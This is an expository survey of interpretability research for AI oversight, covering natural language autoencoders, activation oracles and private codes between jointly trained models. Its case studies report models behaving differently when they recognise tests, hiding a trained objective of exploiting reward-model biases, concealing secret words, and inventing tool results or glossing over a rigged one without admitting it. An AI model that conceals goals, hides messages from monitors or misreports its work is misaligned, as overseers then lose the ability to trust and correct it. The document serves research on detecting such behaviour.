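The chess tutor could also build on existing work. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) connects a chess network to a small language model so that the language model can draw on the network's activations as it writes. The combined system, QUEEN, explains its choice of move and plays at an estimated rating of 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 on the same scale. At that level it could teach most players something, though probably not the four champions. Bhaskar and colleagues evaluated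 its explanations by playing strength, success on puzzles and language models' ratings of coherence, none of which measures whether a reader learns anything.

Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, tested written descriptions of chess strategies on human readers. They gave OpenAI's o3 model a chess engine's best moves for a puzzle, including its answers to several of the opponent's possible replies, and had o3 describe the strategy. Thirty students attempted puzzles with no description, with one from a chess manual, or with one from o3. Their score was the estimated chance of winning from the final position, and perfect play would have scored 0.722.

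| Opponent's replies | No description | From the manual | From o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engine's best reply each time | 0.452 | 0.573 | 0.604 |
| The most damaging of three good replies | 0.437 | 0.531 | 0.513 |

Both kinds of description helped. The students did better with o3's text when the opponent followed the expected line, and slightly better with the manual when the opponent could deviate from it, although these differences are small compared with the variation between players. o3's text may prepare readers less well for surprises, which a test that followed only the expected line would not have shown. The students could read the description while they played, so the scores don't show what they would have remembered without it.

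In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested learning more directly. A program learned to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that divides the remaining possibilities most evenly. Language models turned the program's rules into explanations. After studying, participants chose tests for new circuits, for blocked water pipes and for finding a number in an ordered list. The models' explanations gave them no advantage over learning from examples alone. Short explanations by experts helped only participants who had performed better at the start. The researchers call these results exploratory, and experts already knew the strategy.

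### Objections to learning by conversation

Kim and colleagues concede that their approach needs a cooperative model. In mid-2025 they judged that most advanced models didn't consistently show severe, overt deception, and they wanted people to learn as much as possible while that remained true. For high-stakes work such as auditing a model for hidden goals, they recommend "inspective" methods, which examine the network directly.

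They also accept that conversation sacrifices completeness. A person and a model could talk for hours without discussing an important behavior, while researchers who trace a network's mechanisms at least aim to account for everything. An overseer who successfully learns one of a model's concepts therefore gains no assurance about the others.

Another objection is that a conversation leaves no fixed result, such as a list of features, for other people to inspect and dispute. Kim and colleagues answer that the model can write a summary at the end, like the minutes of a meeting, and the person can help improve it. But someone who reads only the summary has even less to go on than the overhearers in Schober and Clark's experiment, who heard every word. A set of new cases, with the model's answer to each, would be more useful to an outsider, who could try to predict the answers.

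The objection Kim and colleagues take most seriously is that the method is hard to evaluate. The person's questions determine what the model explains, so the person is part of the method, which Kim and colleagues call "human-entangled-in-the-loop". Researchers can't rerun the method with the person held constant, and two people with the same training may need different explanations. Kim and colleagues suggest judging the method by its results. If researchers can look up the model's answer, they can test whether the person predicts it for new examples. Otherwise, they can measure success at a task, such as whether a chess player's rating rises.

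Kim and colleagues also propose using language models in place of human learners during development, to save time and money. The later experiments give reason not to rely on this. Against an opponent who could deviate, o3 played better using its own kind of description (0.619) than using the manual (0.588), while the students did slightly better with the manual. Language models acting as judges also preferred the explanations that gave Ai and colleagues' participants no advantage. If developers tune a tutor on simulated students, it might become good at teaching models rather than people.

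Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, object that an interpretation reached through conversation depends on the path the conversation happens to take, which makes results hard to reproduce and their causes hard to isolate. They add that a model's fluent reasons may not reflect the computation behind its output, which further conversation would not necessarily reveal.

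Kim and colleagues raised much of the first problem themselves. A test on new cases, like the one for "brask", partly answers it. If several people learned a concept in separate conversations and then all sorted the same new examples the way the model does, the differences between their conversations wouldn't matter much.

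## Can activations be translated into ordinary sentences?

An overseer who learns about a model by talking with it depends on what the model can and will report. Researchers can instead train a second copy of the model to describe the first copy's activations in words, and test the descriptions by training a third copy to reconstruct the activations from them alone. The second and third copies together are called a natural language autoencoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents this method, which the researchers developed at Anthropic and used to examine Claude models before release.

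The verbalizer and the reconstructor play a reference game in which the target is an activation from one layer of the model, at one position in a text. The verbalizer describes the activation in a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor has to reproduce the original list of numbers from that description alone. The model under study stays frozen and only supplies activations, whereas in the injection experiments researchers ask the model about itself.

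### How the two models learn

The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the activation inserted where the embedding of a word would normally go. The reconstructor is a copy of the model cut off at the layer the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned adjustment turns its own activation at the last token into its guess. Training tries to minimize

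*L* = the average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

where *h* is the activation, *z* is the verbalizer's description of it, and *R*(*z*) is the reconstructor's guess. The double bars and the square mean that we subtract the guess from the activation entry by entry, square the differences and add them up.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, 1 − *L*/*V*. *L* is the reconstructor's average squared error, and *V* is the average squared error from always guessing the average activation. Suppose there are two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which is at a squared distance of 0.5 from each, so *V* is 0.5. If the reconstructor guesses (0.7, 0.1) for the first and (0.2, 0.6) for the second, the squared errors are 0.10 and 0.20, so *L* is 0.15. The fraction explained is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. It would be 1 for perfect guesses and 0 for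 guessing the average every time.

A fresh copy of the model has never received an activation in place of a word, so its descriptions are nonsense. The team therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 read the beginnings of many texts and summarize each by listing the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what came next. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This alone usually gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Opus had seen only the texts, so its summaries were educated guesses about what the activations contained.

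The two models then trained together. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning trains it to favor those that lead to better reconstructions. The reconstructor learns to make closer guesses from these descriptions. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from straying too far from how it first wrote. Scores rose to between 0.6 and 0.8, and each doubling of the training added roughly the same amount.

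The loss doesn't depend on whether a description is true or even readable. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that good reconstruction is used to test whether a description is faithful, although nothing in the objective forces it to be. If both models used "safe" for harmful passages, as in arrangement B of the signaling game, they would score just as well. The summaries make such a swap less likely because they start both models off using words in roughly their ordinary senses. In early experiments without the summaries, the text in some runs became garbled while reconstruction kept improving.

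The team checked the finished descriptions for a hidden code by shuffling their parts, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor doesn't seem to rely on peculiar wording or order. But this check can't detect false claims that help the reconstructor, because a false claim is still false when paraphrased.

### Editing a description to change the model

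If a description captures something the model uses, changing the description should show how to change the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 with a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model began the second line, the verbalizer's description mentioned a line ending in "rabbit".

The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" throughout the description. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, then steered the model at the line break with the difference between the two outputs. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one that ended "a mouse in a house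 of a cat".

Because the edited description contained the word "mouse", the vector might simply have made the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalized instead of rewarded, and built a vector as before. With this vector, the model gave odd numbers much more often than it had without it, and more often than with a random vector. This is better evidence that the description had captured how the model represented the situation, because the edit didn't name the new answer. However, small changes to the prompt altered how often the model chose even numbers, and the team couldn't reproduce the behavior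 through Anthropic's public interface.

These edits are a version of the test that changes an internal state to see whether a word's use changes with it, but they work from the words to the state. They are also the only step in the method where people write some of the text.

### A model that answered in Russian

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model would switch to and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

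The descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user's native language as something other than English. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. The faulty data is independent evidence that the descriptions reflected something real, although the team chose which case to present. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that anyone would have thought to ask about the user's native language, and they see the ability to find such unexpected things as the main advantage of a method that needs no question.

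Another case shows why a striking word in a description needs careful interpretation. Opus 4.6 used a calculator tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Some descriptions referred to deception, but only at the position where the model wrote the answer. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. Using a separate method for tracing influences inside the network, they confirmed that the model had worked out its own answer before it called the tool and had relied on that answer.

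### Signs that a model suspects a test

Developers test models in staged situations, and a model that recognizes the staging may behave better than it otherwise would. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unspoken signs of this recognition in 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6. They generated descriptions at 50 random positions in each response and counted the response if a grading model found awareness of a test in any description.

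By this measure, the model showed awareness of being tested in more than 5 percent of responses on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, it never mentioned a test in its output. Anthropic's research summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports a rate of 26 percent on a well-known set of programming problems and 16 percent on a test of destructive actions while coding, but under 1 percent in ordinary user conversations. In a sample of 50 of Anthropic's own coding sessions, the grader flagged two, and both were about designing evaluations.

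Nobody can look up what the model believed, so the team tested the measure by changing the conditions. The measure rose when they steered the model toward the idea of being tested and fell when they steered it away. When Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on all of them, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that some state in the model tracks the difference between evaluation and ordinary use.

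It is harder to say what that state is. The grader counted a description as showing awareness if it referred to a "GPQA-style question", GPQA being a set of difficult science questions used to compare models. A model could recognize the style of such a question without believing that anyone was testing it. "Brask" is ambiguous in the same way, since it could mean "this is a test" or "this is in exam format". The realistic rewrites don't separate the two, because turning an exam question into a chatty request from a chemist removes both. The steering separates them better, since its vector came from comparing two matched prompts, only one of which stated that the model was being tested. But it shows only that the descriptions respond to that state when researchers add it. The mentions in unsteered responses could still be partly about format.

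The measure also misses some of the model's suspicions that it is being tested. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, these suspicions appeared more often in its output than in the descriptions, apparently because the descriptions covered only 50 positions in a long response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare evaluations, and warn that a rate of 20 percent doesn't mean the model thinks it is being tested 20 percent of the time.

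### Finding a hidden objective

The team also tried the method on a model trained to keep a secret. Other researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of the systems that score models during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal why. Another Claude model, working on its own as an auditor, had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting such biases.

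Auditors that could use the verbalizer but not the training data succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent for auditors with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to show one of its habits, then found descriptions that connected the habit to known biases of reward models. The verbalizer didn't help auditors find significantly more of the habits. When it was trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the network, its descriptions mentioned particular biases but never the idea that connects them. That idea appeared only in descriptions of a layer just before the middle.

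For this test, the verbalizer started as a copy of the model with the secret, so it had also learned about the invented study. Its information about the study might have come from that training instead of the activation. This might not matter to an auditor, because either way the information came from the model under investigation, but it does matter to someone who wants to know what a particular activation represents.

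### False details and declining prose

The descriptions often contain plainly false claims about the text. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even though reconstruction improved.

Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were still related to the subject. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighboring positions were also more likely to be true. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too inconsistent to identify individual false claims. The researchers therefore look for themes and repeated points in the descriptions, then check any finding by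 other means. They could test only claims about the text. Claims about what the model is thinking may be just as unreliable, and there is no text to check them against.

The quality of the writing declined steadily during training, which rewarded only reconstruction. Better reconstruction also doesn't always make descriptions more useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tracked several abilities over 500 rounds of training on Qwen3-8B. All of them improved in the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for solving a mathematics problem or to reveal when a book was written. The models may have dropped this information in favor of details that helped more with rebuilding the activation.

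Bazzani and Mossing also had a judge model reward true claims and penalize false ones. Using this reward in a short final phase of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When they used it throughout training, the verbalizer's descriptions became vague, and vague claims are less likely to be false.

### Asking questions about an activation

An overseer who already has a question can use an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by giving a copy of the model some extra training. They add the activations to the copy's own at placeholder positions in the prompt, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The roughly one million training examples came from three tasks:

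- answering questions about a model's hidden instructions
- answering yes or no to questions about a text
- predicting the words just before or after the activation

These tasks have known answers, so the training doesn't need a reconstructor. Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracles identified the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method.

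An oracle's answers depend on how people phrase the question. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings changed the scores by up to 10 percent in either direction. In one example, the question changed from why the assistant gave an answer to whether it did so out of ethical concern. The second question suggests a reason, and an oracle can make up a plausible explanation around it. The verbalizer gets the same prompt every time, so it gets no such hint.

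*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reached a similar conclusion about the public oracles for Qwen3. Their answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and confidently false when the researchers pressed for details. Part of this is a measurement problem. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), an oracle asked to detect flattery of a user's opinions was right only half the time because it tended to answer "no" to everything. But when cases were ranked by how close the oracle came to answering "yes", a real case ranked above a false one 83 percent of the time.

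Repeating a question helps people tell which answers to trust. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues' oracle was right 47 percent of the time. Keeping only the cases where at least 8 of 10 answers agreed raised this to 94 percent, but meant discarding four cases in five. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) also found that agreement among 20 answers was the best guide to confidence when the oracle answers freely. If the overseer can list the possible answers beforehand, having the oracle score each one works better.

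An oracle can also share the blind spots of the model it came from. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in an activation from whether an oracle can put it into words. Oracles built from a model that had learned to conceal a word were poor at recovering it.

### Is the description only about the text?

A convincing description could still lack the privileged access that Singh and colleagues require of a model's own reports. The verbalizer might only recover the input text from the activation, then write what anyone could have written after reading that text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests this objection on two earlier methods. One, Patchscopes, inserts activations into a copy of the model that has had no further training. The other trains the copy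 to answer questions about them, as Karvonen and colleagues later did on a larger scale.

Li and colleagues began with tests that other researchers had used as evidence for these methods, such as naming a country's currency from activations for the country's name. The trained verbalizer for Llama 3.1 8B was right 64 percent of the time, and so was an ordinary copy of Llama given only the text and the question. For Ministral 8B, answering from the text alone was more accurate than using the verbalizer, at 68 percent to 61. These tests therefore can't show that a verbalizer reveals anything about the model. They also trained a model to rebuild the text from the activations. On most of the tasks, an ordinary Llama answering from the rebuilt text did about as well as the trained verbalizer.

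They then created a test whose answers weren't in the prompt text. They trained the target model on facts about invented people, including favorite foods and sports that don't exist, and gave the verbalizer activations from prompts about those people. Neither method answered any question correctly. In the reverse experiment, the verbalizer had learned the invented facts and the target model hadn't. The trained verbalizer's answers matched those facts 12 to 45 percent of the time, depending on the question. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, since each question had at most about ten possible answers, but a verbalizer that guesses from its own knowledge is still not describing the activation.

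Karvonen and colleagues, replying to an earlier version of this work, ran a similar test with real foods and sports assigned at random to invented people. Their open-model oracles named the right food or sport about 14 percent of the time, up from 5 percent without training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35 percent of the time. The oracles can therefore recover some of a model's knowledge, but not reliably enough for an overseer to depend on a single answer.

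*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest evidence that a verbalizer's descriptions draw on the activations. The researchers trained three versions of each of four open models, one to conceal the word "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". They gave all three versions the same prompt, which contained none of the words, and described the activations with a verbalizer trained only on the original model. At positions where the text was identical, the descriptions named the version's own secret word 12 to 25 percent of the time, and another version's word at most 2.8 percent of the time. Neither the text nor the verbalizer's own knowledge can explain this difference, because the text was the same for all three versions and the verbalizer was never trained on the secrets.

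In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the altered versions and had the verbalizer describe the difference. This recovered the secret word for most of the versions they tried.

Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language, either from the text or from descriptions of Qwen's own activations as it read the text. Qwen did better with the descriptions under almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, so the descriptions contained information that Qwen had picked up from the text but couldn't report when asked. However, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so an overseer with access to a stronger model would have learned more by having it read the text.

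These results show that descriptions can convey information beyond the text. They don't show that any particular sentence in a description does so, and the secrets were single ordinary words deliberately trained into the model. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a less encouraging study, in which descriptions and several other activation-based methods were no more useful than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behavior.

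### Familiar words without a human partner

For a shared vocabulary, the great attraction of this approach is that the words already exist. A sparse autoencoder produces directions that somebody then has to label, and a neologism has to be taught. A natural language autoencoder goes straight to English, and anyone can read the result, search it or argue with it. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that a verbalizer could sometimes even label the directions from a sparse autoencoder, although nobody had trained it to. (They call this experiment very unscientific.)

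But no person helps decide what the words mean. Opus wrote the summaries that the verbalizer learned from, and a copy of the same model judges whether a description is good enough. Similarly, two copies of GPT-5 did well together at the tangram game without becoming easier for people to understand. When Lin and Chanin gave a reconstructor labels from another source, the vectors it produced almost never matched the directions the labels described. They suspect a mistake in their approach, and short labels are very different from the paragraphs the reconstructor trained on. Still, the reconstructor's success with the verbalizer's descriptions is no evidence that it would work with an overseer's.

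The method also doesn't give concepts fixed names, because the verbalizer writes new paragraphs for every activation and training doesn't reward it for using the same word when a concept recurs. An overseer who sees "constructed scenario" in one description and "evaluation context" in another has to decide whether they refer to one concept or two. If the model has a concept with no English word, the verbalizer can at best describe it at length, because the penalty that keeps its prose readable also makes it less likely to coin a term. The concept might also fall within the 20 to 40 percent of the variance that the descriptions don't capture.

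Another recent method would give people more of a role. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, start with a list of candidate phrases, such as "black hole", and compute a vector for each from the model's activations as it processes the phrase. They then rank the phrases by how well their vectors match the activation in question. In tests on five models, the right phrase was among the top ten results 80 to 99 percent of the time when the researchers put it on the list, but 23 to 62 percent of the time when the method had to come up with the candidates itself. The method was therefore much better at ranking candidates than at finding them. An overseer could propose a candidate and see how it ranks against others, but only if a phrase for the concept already exists.

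## How can a description pick out the right activation and still be false?

In a test by Denamganaï, a verbalizer described an activation from a conversation about trademark law. The description contained nine claims, including that the user wanted help with trademark compliance. Changing "trademark" to "copyright" gives a second description with one false claim. If this activation were mixed with others from conversations about cooking, football and train timetables, either description would be enough to find it, because none of the others involves intellectual property.

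An overseer who wants to know what a model is representing needs to tell a true description of an activation from a similar false one, an ability called discrimination. In a natural language autoencoder, a verbalizer describes an activation and a reconstructor rebuilds it from the description. The autoencoder learns only something close to identification, which is using a description to find the right activation among unrelated ones.

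### Two different games

In October 2026 Denamganaï set out this problem as a mismatch between two reference games. In training, the verbalizer and reconstructor try to minimize

*J* = the average of 1 − cos(*h*, *R*(*z*))

where *h*, *z* and *R*(*z*) are again the activation, its description and the reconstructor's guess. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. No other activation and no rival description appears in the formula, so training never asks a description to rule anything out.

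An overseer, by contrast, has to use the description to decide whether a particular claim is true or false, but the verbalizer never sees the alternatives she is considering. In the tangram task, a director who notices that two figures look like skaters can mention the arms to tell them apart. A verbalizer is like a director who can see only one card, so its description will distinguish that card from a similar one only by luck or habit.

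### One false claim

To measure the difference, Denamganaï used a released verbalizer and reconstructor for Qwen2.5-7B, along with activations from 40 conversations. The reconstructor stood in for the overseer. It turned each candidate description into a vector and picked the candidate whose vector was closer to the real activation. This setup favors the tool, because a human overseer never sees the activation and hasn't trained alongside the verbalizer.

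Another model wrote the near misses by changing one claim at a time and keeping at least 96 percent of the words unchanged. Many of its edits only swapped synonyms, such as "advantages" for "benefits", so Denamganaï kept only the near misses that a judge model confirmed had changed in meaning. That left 35 conversations for the one-claim comparison.

| Rival to the original description | How often the original won |
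|---|---|
| Description of an activation from another conversation | 100% (320 of 320) |
| Original with one claim made false | 60.2% |
| Original with one word swapped mechanically | 48 to 51% |

The 95 percent interval on the 60.2 percent runs from 47 to 73, so the reconstructor may have done no better than chance. Making two or four claims false instead of one didn't clearly help. Among 40 activations, the altered descriptions still identified the right one 94.9 percent of the time, compared with 95.0 percent for the originals.

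A false description can still pick out the right activation because changing one word barely affects the reconstructor's error. The reconstructor's guess is typically about 22 degrees away from the real activation. Changing one word moves the guess by 1.6 degrees, almost entirely sideways relative to the activation. If two points are 22 units apart and one moves 1.6 units sideways, the new distance is √(22² + 1.6²), or 22.06. Consistent with this, making one claim false added about 0.06 degrees to the error on average, while using a description from another conversation added nearly 24. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true added 1.78 degrees, so a true description in new words produced a larger error than a false one in nearly the same words.

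These results come from one run on one small model, and they cover only claims about the input text. An overseer could check such claims by reading the conversation, and Denamganaï hasn't yet tested how well a listener with only the conversation would do. Claims about what the model plans or suspects matter more for oversight, and the reconstructor might do better or worse on them.

The test also relies on the original description being true, but the verbalizer often gets details wrong. If the original claim was false, the listener has to choose between two false claims. Suppose this happened for half the rivals and the listener could only guess on those. It would then need to be right 70 percent of the time on the other half to average 60 percent overall. The result may therefore understate how well a description separates a true claim from a false one.

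### Which claims does the reconstruction depend on?

Hiskias Dingeto's *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (July 2026) audits descriptions one claim at a time. For each claim, a judge model changes that claim to a false alternative and leaves the rest of the description as it was. The audit then measures

drop = *r*(*z*) − *r*(*z*′)

where *z* is the original description, *z*′ is the altered one, and *r* is a reconstruction score that is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match. A large drop means that the reconstruction depends on the claim.

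The descriptions from a released verbalizer for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84 on average. Of 1,517 specific claims in them, only 2.1 percent caused a drop of more than 0.05. The share was 4.2 percent with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6 percent with 0.10. Dingeto calls these figures lower bounds because reconstruction is insensitive. In a separate check, it detected only 28 percent of the topics that the activation was known to encode. A rough correction for that would raise 2.1 percent to about 8 percent, although topics and specific claims may not be equally easy to detect.

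How the judge edits also affects the audit's results. One judge model often rewrote the surrounding text along with the claim, which inflated the apparent dependence about sevenfold. Dingeto used a different judge, whose edits changed only the intended claim 99.3 percent of the time.

Single claims matter little to the score because the reconstructor relies on the general subject, which many words convey together. Paraphrasing a whole description lowered its score only from 0.84 to 0.75, but blanking out all the content words lowered it to 0.04. The activation may not contain the details at all. Simple probes recovered specific facts from it about a third as well as they recovered the general subject. If a verbalizer states a detail that the activation lacks, it has made that detail up, and nothing in training discourages this.

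In *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), Zhang and Turner tested how well activations can be reconstructed from false descriptions. A verbalizer is normally trained first on Claude's summaries of texts, but they used false statements that Claude had written, loosely related to each text. For an announcement of a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the art originated in Portuguese fishing villages. After joint training, the pair that had started with false statements explained 68 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 70 percent for a normal pair. Yet a judge model rated only 0.7 percent of the verbalizer's claims as plausible.

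The normal pair also did poorly. The share of its claims that were plausible fell from 21 percent at the start of joint training to 7.6 percent at the end. Zhang and Turner used a small model and a fifth of the usual documents, and they point out that Anthropic's verbalizer for Opus 4.6 did much better. For that verbalizer, 64 percent of claims about themes and 24 percent of claims about details held up. But its reconstructions were worse than theirs, which is more evidence that reconstruction quality is a poor guide to a description's accuracy.

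In another run, every starting summary ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage. That sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 rounds of training, while false statements that varied with the activation remained. The Carthage sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor.

Zhang and Turner offer two explanations for the success of the pair that started from falsehoods. One is that a little true information helps a lot, since Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to make everything false. A verbalizer trained only on the part of the summary about that last word still reached 67 percent. The other is that the false claims varied regularly with the text, and the reconstructor learned to use that pattern.

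### False words that carry information

The second explanation is a private code, wording that carries information between two jointly trained models but doesn't have its ordinary meaning. To look for such codes, Dingeto built a setting in which the truth of every claim is known. Small networks learned from 120,000 stories made by filling in a template with a name, place, object, activity and ending. The audit took activations from a point after the name, place and object had appeared but before the activity and ending.

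In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer described "Mia at the market carrying a mirror", yet the reconstruction was excellent, scoring 0.94. Changing the true word "Mia" lowered the score by only 0.01, while changing the false word "market" or "mirror" lowered it by about 0.1. The reconstructor had evidently learned to use these false words as signals, much as the receiver in Lewis's game can learn to block whatever the sender calls "safe".

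Private codes appeared in all five runs of the standard training, across two kinds of story. For the affected blanks, the percentage of claims that the reconstruction depended on was 30 to 80 points higher than the percentage that were true.

Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the pair's descriptions. With the original reconstructor, the score depended on 53 to 89 percent of the claims in the coded blanks. With the independent one, it depended on 8 to 23 percent. Dependence on true claims did not fall, as it should have if the new reconstructor were just worse. This is good evidence that the false words worked only within a pair that had trained together.

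### Do released systems have private codes?

Tests on released systems seem to point the other way.

| Test | System | Change | Listener | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude verbalizers | Paraphrase, reorder or translate the description | Trained partner | Small loss |
| Denamganaï | Released Qwen2.5-7B pair | An outside model rewrites the description | Trained partner | Median loss 2.1% of the distance to another activation's description |
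| Dingeto | Small networks, template stories | None | Independent reconstructor | Coded words lose most of their effect |

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the first two tests change the words but still use the trained partner as the listener. Rewording can expose a code that depends on odd phrasing or exact word choice. But a paraphrase of "at the market" might be "at the bazaar", which the trained partner could still take as the signal for a forest.

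The template stories also make it easier for the verbalizer to develop a code. Each description fills five blanks from lists of 6 to 20 words, and the network hasn't yet reached the contents of two of the blanks, so the verbalizer has spare words it can use for anything. Released verbalizers write free prose, and a penalty keeps them close to their initial style. Their initial training on summaries probably also helps prevent codes, but it may not be enough, since the verbalizers in the template setting also began with correct descriptions.

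Dingeto's own audit is some evidence against codes made of false claims in the released Qwen pair. If the reconstruction depends on hardly any single specific claim, then few false claims can be carrying much information by themselves, though they could still do so together. But the effect isn't confined to tiny networks built for the purpose. When Dingeto trained a verbalizer for Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, the reconstruction depended on 48 percent of the words the verbalizer listed as being in the text, but only 6 percent of those words had been there.

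Testing a released system with an independent listener would settle the matter. Denamganaï describes an experiment by Audrey Anurin that comes close, in which one model's reconstructor read descriptions written for another model. It could still use them, but reconstruction worsened by an amount equal to roughly 20 to 60 percent of the gain from joint training. Much of what these descriptions convey is therefore usable by an outside reader, though some of it works best between models trained together. But two models also represent the same text differently, which could explain part of the loss even if the jointly trained models share no private code.

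The rewording tests also leave some questions open. In Denamganaï's test, 5 percent of the rewrites lost more than a quarter of the distance to another activation's description, although the judge found no change in meaning. A person reading the rewrites couldn't have predicted which ones. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed contradictory claims to make descriptions more coherent, reconstruction got substantially worse. They reasonably attribute this to lost information, but contradictory claims can't all be true, so some of that information may have been in false ones. They also think enough further training would probably produce hidden codes.

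The released systems seem to communicate mostly in plain English, but their false claims could still be harmful. The template stories show that the standard training objective permits private codes, but they don't show how common such codes are in large models.

### What a state is and what it does

Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld make a more general objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026). They object to the criterion in Anthropic's research summary that an explanation is good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. They imagine a description with two parts. The first identifies a state by listing words that activate it, such as "sorry" or "unfortunately". The second characterizes the state by giving it a role in what the model does, explaining it as the model's decision to break bad news gently.

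A reconstructor may need only the first part of a description. If so, deleting the second part doesn't make the reconstruction worse, and replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, makes it worse only to the extent that the new words move the vector. Frege's distinction between what an expression refers to and how it presents it applies here. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first phrase helps explain why a model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas.

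An intervention can test a feature's role directly. In the Dallas example, researchers replaced the model's internal feature for Texas with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had played no part in the answer, replacing it should not have changed the answer.

In the deletion test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, true claims mattered more to reconstruction than false ones, which might suggest that the score tracks truth. Šekrst and Geld reply that true claims about a text also tend to be closest to its subject, so closeness alone would produce the same result. The deleted claims were also all about the text, not about what the model was doing with it.

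The best reply to Šekrst and Geld is that nobody has to rely on the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description about rewards for even numbers, and steering the model with the edit changed its choices. They also supported their case studies with other methods. Šekrst and Geld accept all this, but answer that the edit shows only that the state affects the choice, not whether the state is a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency toward some output. They also argue that independent checks are missing for the very things the tool is meant to detect, such as a hidden goal that nobody planted in the model.

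That is true of hidden goals in deployed models, but researchers can create other situations in which they know what a model did and why. Bazzani and Mossing created two such situations. In one, they showed 30 multiple-choice questions to Qwen3-8B with a mark beside each right answer, then one with the mark beside a wrong answer. If Qwen chose the marked answer but got the question right without the mark, the mark had misled it. A judge then had to tell from descriptions alone whether this had happened. In the other, Qwen had to look something up with a broken tool, and the researchers kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Some of the descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records".

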